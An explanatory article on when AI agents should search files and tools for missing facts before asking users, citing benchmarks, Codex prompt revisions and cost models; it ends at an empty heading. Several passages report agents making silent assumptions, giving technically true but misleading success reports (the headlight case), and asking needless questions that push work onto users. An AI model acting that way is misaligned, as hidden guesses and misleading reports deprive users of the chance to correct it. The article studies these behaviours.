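# When an AI agent should look for missing information itself before asking the user

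## What does it mean for an agent to look before it asks?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. For example, it might search a folder, read the results, run a command and read the output. Users rarely spell out everything a task requires. They might write "Fix the login bug" without naming the file that holds the login code, or "move me to a later flight" without specifying how much later. The agent can often find the missing information itself by reading files, querying a database or searching old messages, or it can ask the user. An agent looks before it asks when it first checks the files and databases likely to hold the answer, and asks only about what the user alone can settle.

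*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that fail to help a customer who wants a later flight. One asks what "later" means but also asks for a ticket number that its own tools could have returned, and the task stalls. The other looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. A third agent succeeds by asking about the time and looking up the rest. It asks first because it can't usefully search for flights until it knows what the customer wants. Looking before asking therefore means getting each piece of missing information from the source that has it, even if the agent sometimes has to ask first. Li and colleagues also sorted 19,022 events from τ-bench, a test that simulates retail and airline customer service, and found that 89.1% concerned the state of the world, such as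 records and company policy, while 10.9% concerned the user. Customer service relies on databases, so the split would probably be more even for an agent that plans weddings.

### Tools, environment and user

The environment is everything the agent's tools can reach. For a coding agent, that includes files, version history and the output of test runs. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) describes the environment of a simulated in-car assistant. It holds device states that the agent can change, such as window positions and lights; fixed facts, such as the car's location and the driver's stored preferences; and databases of routes, charging stations, contacts and calendar entries. The assistant has 29 "get" tools, which return information, and 27 "set" tools, which change something. Inspection means using "get" tools to fill a gap in the request. Reading a window's position counts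 as inspection, but closing the window to find out whether it was open does not.

An agent's list of tools can include one for asking the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, defines such a tool, ask_user, whose only required field is the text of the question. The model calls it as it would call a search and gets a reply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar tool in its software kit for building agents. It can be listed alongside the tools for reading and searching files. Each call carries one to four multiple-choice questions, and work pauses until the user answers. Anthropic's documentation separates these clarifying questions about what the user wants, such as "Which database should the new project use?", from requests for permission, such as "May I delete these files?"

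Robots can have the same arrangement. The robot agent in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) has one tool for asking a person a question and waiting for the answer, and another for telling a person something without waiting. Its designers intend it to ask only as a last resort, after it has consulted its current observations. Other systems have no special tool for asking, so the agent writes a message to the user. In either case, the agent chooses at each step whether to look further, ask or act.

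### Kinds of gap and four responses

Information is missing when the request leaves out something the task requires. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. A request is ambiguous when it fits more than one thing. In an example from *AppWorld-UL* (2026), "Return the shirt I bought last week" seems clear until the agent finds several recent shirts in the order history. A request is contradictory when its requirements cannot all be met at once. The in-car assistant's rules forbid high beams while the fog lights are on, so a driver who wants both must give one up.

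An agent can respond to any of these in four ways: inspect the environment, ask the user, proceed on a stated assumption (choosing an answer and telling the user it did so), or make a silent assumption (guessing and telling nobody). Agents often mix these within one task, and looking something up does not rule out a silent assumption, because the agent may have guessed what to look up. In the watchlist case, the untrained model guessed that the company was Apple, looked up Apple's ticker symbol, and added the stock. When the user later named Zeta Corp, the model added that too but left Apple on the list.

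How often agents make assumptions silently seems to depend a lot on who built them. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and gave every model the same four tools: web search, code execution, asking the user, and submitting a final answer. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, with exceptions among the smaller ones, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. Another language model assigned these labels and agreed with the majority of three human annotators in about 84% of the cases used to check it, so the broad pattern deserves more trust than any single label. In one example from the paper, a traveller who relies on public transport books accommodation from an agent's plan, then discovers that the plan assumed a car, which a single sentence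 in the plan could have disclosed before the booking.

They also record a response that falls between the four. When a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. Answering every possible interpretation works when the output is text and there are only a few interpretations, but an agent that has to switch on a light or book a seat must usually pick one.

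### The headlight example

*TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on making agents behave more consistently, compares two agents on one task from the in-car benchmark. Both run on GPT-5.5, but only one has a bank of written guidance. In the task, it is dark and the low beams are already on when the driver tells the assistant to turn on the headlights.

The agent without the guidance assumes that "headlights" means the low beams, switches them on, and reports that the low beams are on. The report is true, but the driver can see no better than before. An attentive driver might catch the mistake from the wording of the report, but the agent gives no hint that it chose between two readings.

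The agent with the guidance reads the status of the exterior lights and finds that the low beams are on and the high beams and fog lights are off, so it infers that the driver means the high beams. It tells the driver this, explains that high beams need the driver's confirmation, and switches them on after the driver agrees.

The comparison does not include the two remaining responses, which are to ask at once and to proceed on a stated assumption. An agent that asked at once might say, "Low beams or high beams?" That would probably lead to the right lights, but someone driving in the dark would have to choose between options that the car's own status could have narrowed down. The benchmark counts such a question as an error because, on tasks of this type, the agent may ask the driver to confirm a single option but not to choose among several. An agent that proceeded on a stated assumption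 might say, "I've taken that to mean the low beams. Tell me if you wanted the high beams." Its action would be as useless as the silent agent's, but the driver could correct it with one word.

The agent that checked the lights still had to infer what the driver wanted, because the status reading showed only which lights were on. The driver might not have noticed that the low beams were already on, or might have wanted the fog lights. The agent asked for permission to turn on the high beams, as the rules required, and this also gave the driver a chance to reject the inference. Without that step the result here would have been the same, but if the inference had been wrong, the driver would have found out only after the high beams came on.

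### From filling in a form to looking things up

Dialogue systems have dealt with incomplete requests since the 1970s, mostly by asking. GUS, a travel planner from 1977, introduced the frame, which is in effect a form with a slot for each thing the system needs to know, such as the departure city and date. According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, early commercial systems asked questions until every slot was full, then queried the database and reported the result. Because the query came last, it could save the user few questions. Around 2000, researchers began to train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning, some of them with simulated users, but *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018), a position paper, still criticises a rigid routine in which the user makes a request and the system asks for whatever is missing. A separate line of work from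 the 1970s had treated asking as an action to plan like any other, which is closer to what agents do now. Language models with tools can look things up earlier, while they are still working out what the user wants. An agent may now find the departure city in the user's calendar, for example, where GUS had to ask for it. Ask-before-Plan, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, already combined questions to the user with information gathering by tools, according to the overview in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026).

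### Tests, rewards and repeated tries

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, so that different agents face the same test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The first headlight agent shows why scoring needs this distinction, since its claim of success would have satisfied anyone who read only its report.

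Tests of asking also need someone to answer. Human testers are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a simulated user, a second language model that answers from information hidden from the agent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* deletes part of a task description, and the simulated user supplies the deleted part when the agent asks. Real users are less cooperative, and an overly cooperative simulated user could misrepresent how agents behave in practice, so Song and colleagues modelled their simulated user's writing style and reactions on records of real conversations. Simulated users also make mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues examined the failures in 250 of GPT-5's runs on ambiguous requests and found seven errors by the simulated user, which played a driver.

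Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. Much depends on what the reward counts. If it counts only whether the task succeeded, a needless question costs the agent nothing as long as the work gets done. Li and colleagues instead reward the question itself:

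reward = ℓ(target, given the history, the question and the reply) − ℓ(target, given the history alone)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target, adjusted for the target's length. The target is the user's true goal when the agent asks the user a question, and the correct next action when it makes a query about the world. A reply earns a positive reward if it makes the target more probable, zero if it changes nothing, and a negative reward if it is misleading.

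An agent may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so benchmarks often run every task several times. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three tries, and Pass^3 is the share that it solves in all three. The two figures can differ widely. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on every try, and the tries are independent, Pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while Pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

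The average success rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of all tries. One always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, so its Pass@3 and Pass^3 are both 50%. The other has an even chance of success on every try, which gives it a Pass@3 of 87.5% and a Pass^3 of 12.5%. A driver could learn which requests the first agent can't handle and avoid them, but a request that worked yesterday with the second agent has an even chance of failing today.

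## Which missing facts can the environment supply, and which only the user?

An agent can look up which file defines a function or which database an application uses, but it can't look up whether the user would rather have a feature quickly or have it robust, unless someone has written that decision down. In January 2026 OpenAI included this distinction in the Plan mode instructions for Codex, its coding agent. In Plan mode, Codex studies a repository (a project's files and their history) and works out a plan with the user before it changes any code.

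The 26 January 2026 version of OpenAI's *Improve plan mode prompt* separates "discoverable facts" from "preferences/tradeoffs". Codex must explore before asking about a discoverable fact. It runs targeted searches and reads the places most likely to contain the answer, such as configuration files and the project's data definitions. It must ask about preferences early, offering two to four mutually exclusive options and recommending one. If the user doesn't answer, Codex uses the recommended option and records it in the plan as an assumption.

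It makes sense to treat facts and preferences differently, because a search for a fact usually finds it or at least narrows it down, whereas a search for a preference can return something that only resembles an answer, such as the choice another programmer made three years ago. Preferences also become harder to act on the later the agent learns them. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, warns that a small change to a specification can lead to drastically different code, and that an agent may find it hard to undo what it has already built.

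### When a fact still needs a question

OpenAI lets Codex ask about a fact if its search finds several plausible candidates, if it finds nothing and Codex needs a missing name or context, or if the ambiguity is about what the product should do. Suppose a user asks for a longer session timeout. Codex might find one timeout in the web server's configuration and another in the login service, and only the user knows which one they meant. It might find no timeout because someone set it in a hosting company's control panel that Codex can't open. Or it might find that the code logs people out after 30 minutes while the sign-in page has an option to stay signed in for a month, in which case Codex has all the facts but someone still has to decide how the product should behave.

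The control panel shows that users supply facts as well as preferences. Whether an agent can find a fact itself depends on its tools. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a coding agent that can also read GitHub issues, database schemas and Google Docs while it plans. Such an agent could look up a decision recorded in a meeting document, while an agent confined to the repository would have to ask.

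When Codex does ask about a fact, OpenAI wants it to list the candidates it found, by path or service name, and recommend one. If Codex only asks "Where is the timeout set?", the user has to do the search. If it says "I found timeouts in the web server and the login service. The login service controls how long people stay signed in, so I'd change that one," the user can answer in a word and can also notice if Codex has looked in the wrong place. However, a busy user may accept the recommendation without thinking, and the plan then shows a choice that nobody really considered.

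### How the Codex text changed in early 2026

OpenAI reached these rules through a quick series of edits. On 19 January, *Feat* (Rao, 2026) added instructions for the tool that Codex uses to ask questions. Under an early version, Codex could use the tool only when "genuinely blocked" on a decision that would materially change the plan and that exploration could not resolve. An agent following that rule will seldom ask about preferences, because it can nearly always avoid being blocked by choosing a default.

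OpenAI then told Codex to treat facts and preferences differently. Codex should ask the user to choose between approaches with meaningful tradeoffs, even if it could assume a default, unless the user had said something like "use your best judgement". For facts, it had to run at least two searches before asking, one for the exact term and one for a likely variant.

By 26 January, OpenAI had cut its *Plan prompt* from 221 lines to 41. The edit kept most of the rules in shorter form but removed one that must apply very often. Under that rule, if a search turned up a single best match, Codex was supposed to proceed without asking and record the match as an assumption. The shorter text still gives Codex no reason to ask in that case, but it no longer explicitly requires Codex to tell the user which match it chose. A user who meant a different file would have less chance of catching the mistake.

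Codex's Plan mode prompt was revised several more times on 26 January. Ibrahim (2026), in *prompt*, barred Codex from changing anything in Plan mode, even if the user tells it to go ahead. That evening's version, OpenAI's *plan prompt*, moved exploration ahead of the conversation about what the user wants, which had come first earlier that week, and put it under the heading "explore first, ask second". It also ruled out questions such as "where is this struct?" (a struct is a data structure defined in the code).

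The same version defined what counts as exploration. Codex may run tests and builds that write temporary files, as long as they don't change files whose history the repository tracks. This is a little looser than strict inspection, which writes nothing. OpenAI's first wording contradicted itself because it allowed tests that write snapshots (saved copies of a program's expected output) but also prohibited generating snapshots. Four days later, Ibrahim (2026) removed the prohibition in *plan prompt*.

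Also on 30 January, Baumann added in *plan mode* that Codex must explore at least once before it asks any question, unless it has no repository to explore. This seems to conflict with the advice to ask early about preferences, unless "early" means after a first look but before any detailed design. A first look can improve even a question about preferences, because there's no point in offering a choice of two databases if the project can only use one. But it would have done little for the airline customer who wanted a "later" flight, because the agent had to ask its question first. Baumann reports a manual check in which Codex explored first, which is weak evidence that the instruction works reliably.

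OpenAI revised this file so often in January that the wording has probably changed again since. The rules also depended on the mode. Codex could already use the question tool only in Plan mode. On 3 February, *Improve Default mode prompt (less confusion with Plan mode)* (Cunningham, 2026) added that limit to the tool's description and instructed Codex to favour action and assumptions in Default mode. OpenAI also wrote a template for an Execute mode, which it kept in the code but hid from users. Under this template, as it appears in *Collaboration Style* (Ibrahim, 2026), Codex should ask nothing, make a sensible assumption and state it in the final message. If a search finds nothing, Codex in Plan mode asks for the missing name, while Codex under the Execute template builds the likeliest version and tests it. Sorting a gap as a fact or a preference shows who has the answer, but whether the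 agent should interrupt the user to get it also depends on how much independence the user wants it to have.

### What other developers publish

Other developers also tell their agents to combine reading with asking, though they distinguish facts from preferences less sharply. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher examined the instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He found that Claude is told to read the code and question the user in the same opening phase, then clear up any remaining questions after reviewing its design. The passages he quotes do not sort questions by type. Anthropic's lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, has them give Claude an approved specification and then let it interview them. The specification will already include many of their preferences, so Claude can read those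 instead of asking.

GitHub (2026) describes a Plan mode in which its Copilot agent asks about a feature's scope, requirements and design decisions, most of which are preferences. Google's examples for Gemini CLI are more mixed, and include an architectural choice and the location of a hidden configuration file. A file's location is a plain fact, so OpenAI's rules would allow the agent to ask about it only after a search had failed. Google describes the agent as pausing its research to ask, so it may well have searched first.

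In *ask questions if underspecified*, a set of instructions for coding agents, the security firm Trail of Bits prohibits agents from running commands or editing files until the user has answered the essential questions. The agent may take a small step to learn more, such as reading a configuration file, provided this doesn't commit it to a direction. If the user wants to go ahead without answering, the agent must list its assumptions and wait for the user to confirm or correct them, whereas Codex in Plan mode would adopt its own recommendation. The stricter rule makes sense for a security firm, where a wrong assumption can leave a system vulnerable. For everyday work, it would probably produce many questions about things the agent could have read.

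Shihipar's guide for Anthropic starts from what the user knows and covers a problem that the Codex rules don't. Users don't write down some preferences because they seem too obvious, and they recognise others only on sight. For example, few people can specify a dashboard layout in advance, but most can pick the one they like out of four. A clarifying question won't draw out these preferences, so Shihipar asks Claude for several rough designs and reacts to them. He also asks Claude to search unfamiliar code for issues he hasn't thought of. Such a search can raise questions for the user as well as answer them, because users can't have preferences about problems they don't know about.

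### Three hard cases

Many gaps are part fact and part preference. Suppose a user asks for a new endpoint in an API that has 46 of them (endpoints are the addresses other programs call to use a service). Forty return errors in one format and six in another. The agent can count the formats, but it can't tell from the count which one to use. If the six are the newest, the team may be moving to their format, and an endpoint that copied the majority would have to be converted later. The version history would show their age, and a written convention would be better still. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends recording conventions in a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex reads automatically. If there are several, the one closest to the code takes precedence. If neither the history nor the written guidance settles the choice, the agent can ask the user a specific question: "Six recent endpoints use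 a different error format. Is that the one you want from now on?"

Suppose the documentation gives a limit of 100 search results per page, but an automated test expects 50. Running the test shows what the code does now, but not which number is right. The change history may settle that. If someone lowered the limit to 50 last month and explained that 100 was overloading the database, the documentation is out of date and the agent needn't ask. If both numbers have been there from the start, the team has to decide. Changing the code to match the documentation could put more strain on the database, and changing the documentation could break a promise to customers, so the agent should ask before doing either.

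The third case comes from OpenAI's text, which lists "which UI component should we use?" among the questions Codex shouldn't ask "when exploration can make it clear". A UI component is a reusable piece of a screen, such as a date picker. If an application uses one date picker on all twelve of its forms, a thirteenth form should almost certainly use it too. If the application has an old date picker and a new one, the case resembles the two error formats. If the user has asked for a redesign because the forms look dated, the twelve existing forms show what the user wants to change. The same question can be one of fact or of preference, depending on what the user has asked for.

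### Why past choices are weaker evidence than present wishes

A repository records what people did, so an agent that infers from it what the user wants is assuming several things. It assumes that someone chose the existing arrangement on purpose, but they may have copied it from an example or run out of time. It assumes that the reasons for the choice still hold, but the library that forced it may no longer be in use. It also assumes that the user wants the same thing as the person who made the choice. Some of what looks like a team's convention may also be an earlier coding agent's unstated assumption. If the next agent copies it, the convention will look better established even though nobody chose it.

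The request itself is also evidence of what the user wants, and it often shows that they want something to change. An agent asked to speed up a slow page shouldn't take the current design as proof that the user likes it. Preferences saved from earlier conversations don't prove what the user wants now either, even though they came from the user.

Past practice is still useful, because users generally want new code to fit in with the old and would find it tiresome to confirm every naming convention. The agent can follow past practice, and mention that it did, when a choice is easy to reverse and the request doesn't touch it. Past practice is a poor guide to the thing the user wants changed, or to a choice that other people's systems will depend on. The repository is still better evidence than general industry practice, because it at least shows what this team accepted. According to Shihipar,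 Claude often falls back on general industry practice when a request is vague.

### An example: adding rate limiting to an API

A user writes "add rate limiting to the API", which means capping the number of requests each client may send in a given time. The instruction leaves open at least six things that a competent programmer would have to settle.

| Gap | Type | Where the agent would look | What may remain to ask |
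|---|---|---|---|
| Where in the code to apply the limit | Fact | The entry point and the code that every request passes through | Nothing, unless there are two APIs |
| Where to keep the counts | Fact | The list of dependencies and the deployment files | How many servers run, if the files don't show it |
| What a blocked client receives | Mixed | Existing error replies and the API's documentation | Usually nothing; follow the convention and mention it |
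| What the limit is for | Preference | The issue tracker, for a recent complaint or outage | Whether to stop abuse, protect the database or enforce paid plans |
| What counts as one client | Mixed | The login code, to see how the API identifies callers | Whether to count by account or by network address, if both are possible |
| How high to set the limit | Mixed | Traffic logs, if the agent may read them | How much room to leave above normal use |

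Keeping the counts in the wrong place can undermine the whole feature. If each server keeps its own count in memory, a client whose requests are spread over *n* servers can send up to *n* times the limit. With four servers and a limit of 100 requests a minute, that client could send 400. A shared store, such as a database that all the servers use, avoids this. The agent should therefore find out how many servers there are, which the deployment files will often show. If they don't, the user has to supply the number, even though it is a fact and not a preference.

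The purpose of the limit is the clearest preference of the six, and it helps to settle others. A limit that enforces paid plans has to count by account, because customers pay for accounts. A limit against anonymous abuse may have to count by network address, since an abuser without an account leaves little else to count. The agent should therefore ask about the purpose soon after its first look at the code, because the answer might force it to start again if it had already designed the feature around accounts. The issue tracker may contain a strong hint, such as a report from last week that one client had overloaded the database. The agent can base a recommendation on that report, but the user may have a different problem in mind.

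Logs can supply facts that make it easier to choose a rate limit. If the busiest legitimate client sends 60 requests a minute, the agent can propose 120, explain why, and offer 80 as a stricter alternative. Without the logs, it could only ask "What limit would you like?", which many users couldn't answer. Even with the logs, the agent can't tell whether the user would rather annoy a few heavy customers or risk another overload.

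After a good first look, the agent might need to ask only two questions. It could first ask, "Is this mainly to stop single clients from overloading the database, as in last week's report, or to enforce the paid plans? I'd assume the first." Once the user answers, it can ask how high the limit should be and offer its two figures. It can settle the rest by reading and list its choices in its plan, where the user can correct them.

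A single remark from the user could further reduce what the agent needs to ask. In one example prompt from Shihipar's guide, the user points Claude to a library in vendor/rate-limiter, says it has exactly the backoff behaviour they want (backoff means waiting longer between repeated attempts), and asks Claude to reproduce it in another programming language. How long to wait between attempts would otherwise be a matter of preference, but here the agent can read the answer from the library's code.

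## What does a question cost when the agent could have found the answer?

In the session timeout example, an agent that asks "Which file sets the timeout?" without searching has probably asked a self-answerable question, which is one it could have answered with reasonable effort by looking where it was permitted to look. The user then has to do the search, and will probably be slower at it.

### What the user pays

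Reading a question and typing a reply take little time if the user knows the answer. Otherwise, the user has to open the project, find the file and report back. This effort varies so much between questions that one training method grades it on a three-level scale.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) name other drawbacks of asking in *LHAW*, a study of agents on long tasks with missing information. A question interrupts the user, the task waits for the reply, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. They leave measuring these drawbacks to later work.

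The length of the wait depends mostly on whether the user is there. If an agent asks a question at six in the evening and the user returns at nine the next morning, the task is delayed 15 hours for a reply that takes a minute to write. Even a short wait is long compared with the time an agent usually spends working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. A user who takes five minutes to reply delays the work by more than six such turns.

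Needless questions can also make users read the useful ones less carefully. A user who has answered four questions about file locations may skim a fifth that asks whether customers should be able to recover deleted accounts. This harm is hard to measure because it shows up in the answer to a different question.

The user's attention may be most useful at the start of a task. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which agents build software from incomplete client requirements, compared asking everything before coding with asking throughout. One model passed 30 of 100 tasks only when it asked everything first, and 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the figures were 29 and 3. The questions concerned what the client wanted, so the agents probably couldn't have answered most of them on their own. But the result suggests that agents are bad at fitting late answers into code they have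 already written. That is a reason for them not to use up the user's patience early on with questions about file names, which they could look up.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

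Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of these stops by reason. The last column below is an inference from the wording of each reason.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Could inspection have replaced the question? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Seldom, since most such choices are preferences |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Yes, if Claude could run the test or read the log |
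| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Sometimes |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | No |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | No, since this is a request for permission |

The questions Claude could have answered itself are most likely to be in the 21%. Claude may have asked a user to run a test that it could have run itself, leaving the user to do the agent's work, or it may have had to ask because the fault appeared only on the user's phone. Anthropic's categories don't separate these cases.

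Independent data show a lower rate of asking than Anthropic's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who let a logging tool publish their work with coding agents. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The size of the gap from Anthropic's rate surprised Baumann and colleagues, but the two studies cover different users and partly different months. *SWE-chat* also seems to count only calls to Claude's question tool, which would miss a question that Claude wrote at the end of a message.

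Baumann and colleagues' sample consists of early adopters with public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the logging company's own project. Even so, the agents clearly read far more than they asked. Together they made about 462,000 calls to read files or search for text and file names, and 8,601 calls to the question tool, or roughly 54 to one. Much of that reading had nothing to do with gaps in the request, and the question count may leave out question tools with other names.

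Users may still lose time when an agent rarely asks questions. In the same sessions, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of that context was probably in files that Claude hadn't read.

Neither study shows how many questions the agent could have answered itself. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) gives a detailed account of one project to speed up computing kernels, the small routines that do a program's heaviest calculations. The agent asked the human 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. Yet every large improvement came after the human had questioned a supposed limit or pointed the agent to a different part of the system. The human supplied no missing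 facts, and the agent could already have made each measurement that followed. Whether to stop is partly the user's choice, but an agent that asks "Is this good enough?" before measuring what else is slow gives the user little to base that choice on.

### What looking costs

When an agent inspects files, it uses tokens, the units of text by which developers usually pay for a model. In the sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code, Baumann and colleagues report medians of 2.7 million tokens and $2.71 per 100 lines of code that users kept, which suggests a price of about a dollar per million tokens. At that price, reading 50,000 tokens of files costs five cents. The text then stays in the agent's context, which the model processes again at each step, so over 40 further steps the same files would add up to two million tokens and about two dollars. That is still less than the cost of five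 minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, but an agent that reads everything it can reach could easily spend more.

Irrelevant text in the context costs money to process and can also cause mistakes. An agent that has read six configuration files to find one timeout still has the other settings in its context when it starts to write code, and may use the wrong one.

Looking for the answer also takes time, and a user who is watching may not wait. Anthropic found that 17% of user interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Its figures don't show how often Claude was searching when users interrupted it.

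The most serious risk when an agent looks for the answer itself is a wrong finding. For example, it may find a timeout that no longer has any effect, change it and report success. Such mistakes can stay hidden for some time. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half of those runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. The analysis covers errors of every kind, so wrong findings may take more or less time to surface.

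### When looking first is cheaper

A simple comparison brings these costs together. Let *a* be the cost of asking at once. Looking first costs *s* and finds an answer with probability *q*. A share *e* of the answers found are wrong, and acting on a wrong one costs *L*. If the search finds nothing, the agent asks after all and pays *a* as well. The expected costs are:

asking at once: a

looking first: s + qeL + (1 − q)a

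Looking first is cheaper when s + qeL + (1 − q)a < a, which simplifies to:

q(a − eL) > s

A successful search saves the cost of asking the user, but the answer it finds may be wrong. Searching first is worthwhile only if the expected saving, after allowing for that risk, exceeds the cost of the search.

Suppose a search takes half a minute and a question takes five. The search returns an answer 60% of the time, and 5% of those answers are wrong. If a wrong answer takes 30 minutes to fix, the expected saving before counting search time is 0.6 × (5 − 0.05 × 30) = 2.1 minutes. This is more than the half minute the search takes, so the agent should look. If a wrong answer takes 120 minutes to fix, the expected saving is 0.6 × (5 − 0.05 × 120) = −0.6 minutes, so the agent should ask. Searching first and asking right away take the same expected time when a wrong answer takes about 83 minutes to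 fix.

In the 120-minute case, acting on the search result would not be worthwhile even if the search took no time, because the expected loss from a wrong answer is six minutes, more than the five minutes lost by asking. To make searching worthwhile, the agent would need a more reliable search or some way to check what it found.

The agent could check its finding by asking the user to confirm it. Suppose confirming takes the user one minute, and a user who spots a mistake spends another five giving the right answer. The expected time is then 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 + 0.05 × 5) + 0.4 × 5 = 3.25 minutes. If a mistake wastes 120 minutes, this is better than both asking at once (5 minutes) and acting on the finding without confirmation (6.1 minutes). But the calculation assumes the user spots every mistake. If the user approves half of the wrong findings, the expected time rises to about 5 minutes, the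 same as asking at once. If a mistake wastes only 30 minutes, confirming saves almost no time, because acting on the finding without confirmation takes an expected 3.4 minutes.

The comparison counts a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the user's, though most users would rather the agent spent the time. It also treats every question as equally burdensome, though a run of needless questions makes the next one less welcome. Finally, it allows only one search. An agent that keeps searching without success incurs *s* each time, while its chance of finding anything usually falls. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats exploration as a series of steps that each use resources, with the agent deciding as it goes whether to explore further or commit to an answer.

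The assumption that matters most may be that the user's answer is correct. Users misremember settings and misread questions. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt to individual users, gives each clarifying question a fixed cost and some chance of a wrong answer. If the user is wrong with probability *r*, and a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, the condition becomes:

q(a − (e − r)L) > s

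If *L* is 120 minutes and the user is wrong just 2% of the time, the left side rises from −0.6 to 0.84, so the agent should look first. Asking about a fact therefore makes sense only if the user is clearly more reliable than the files, which is often true for recent decisions but less likely for line numbers, version numbers or the exact value of a setting.

### What a question gained in LHAW

Pu and colleagues measured how much agents gain by asking. They started with tasks that agents could at least partly complete when given full instructions. A language model then deleted one or two pieces of information from each, such as a file name or a spending limit. This produced 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many outside tools; 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real code; and 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm.

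Pu and colleagues sorted the variants by running agents on each one several times with nobody to ask. In 121 "outcome-critical" variants, every attempt failed. In 94 "divergent" variants, some attempts succeeded and the results varied. In 70 "benign" variants, the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. They discarded variants in which the deletion had created a different valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

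The agents then got a tool for asking a simulated user, who knew the deleted text. Pu and colleagues told the agents that the task might lack critical information, so they probably asked more than they would have unprompted. The results for MCP-Atlas are below. Success means solving the task in at least one of three tries. Gain per question is the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions.

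| Model | Tries in which it asked | Success without asking | Success with asking | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |

With 100 variants, one percentage point is one more task solved, so GPT-5.2 asked about 14 questions for each extra task and Sonnet about 6. If each question takes the user five minutes, each extra task takes roughly 70 minutes of the user's time with GPT-5.2 and 30 with Sonnet. Whether GPT-5.2 asked too much depends on how much the user values a finished task.

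The gains came mainly from the outcome-critical variants, where Opus rose from 14% to 70%. On the divergent variants, it rose only from 73% to 77%. On the benign variants, GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask, but with 20 variants that is a difference of two tasks.

Gain per question can make an agent that rarely asks look better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of tries. Its success rate rose by 4.8 points to 36.5%. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of tries and gained only 0.04 per question, but reached 40.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

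In a further test, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet either that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, or that the user was sitting in the session waiting to answer. They measured progress as the share of intermediate checks passed. With the executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. With the original instructions it asked 186 and gained 23.3, and with the waiting user it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 additional questions added 6.6 points and the next 80 only 2.3, so each of the later questions added about a quarter as much on average. Adding two or three sentences about the user's availability and when to ask or guess was enough to change how often Sonnet asked.

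Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. A language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its tries, against 8% to 22% for the other models. It found that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its tries and Gemini 3 Pro in 27%, but the Claude models were close, at 25%. These figures cover only tries in which the agent asked at least one question, so they leave out those in which it guessed instead. All five models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

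### Questions whose answers lay in the files

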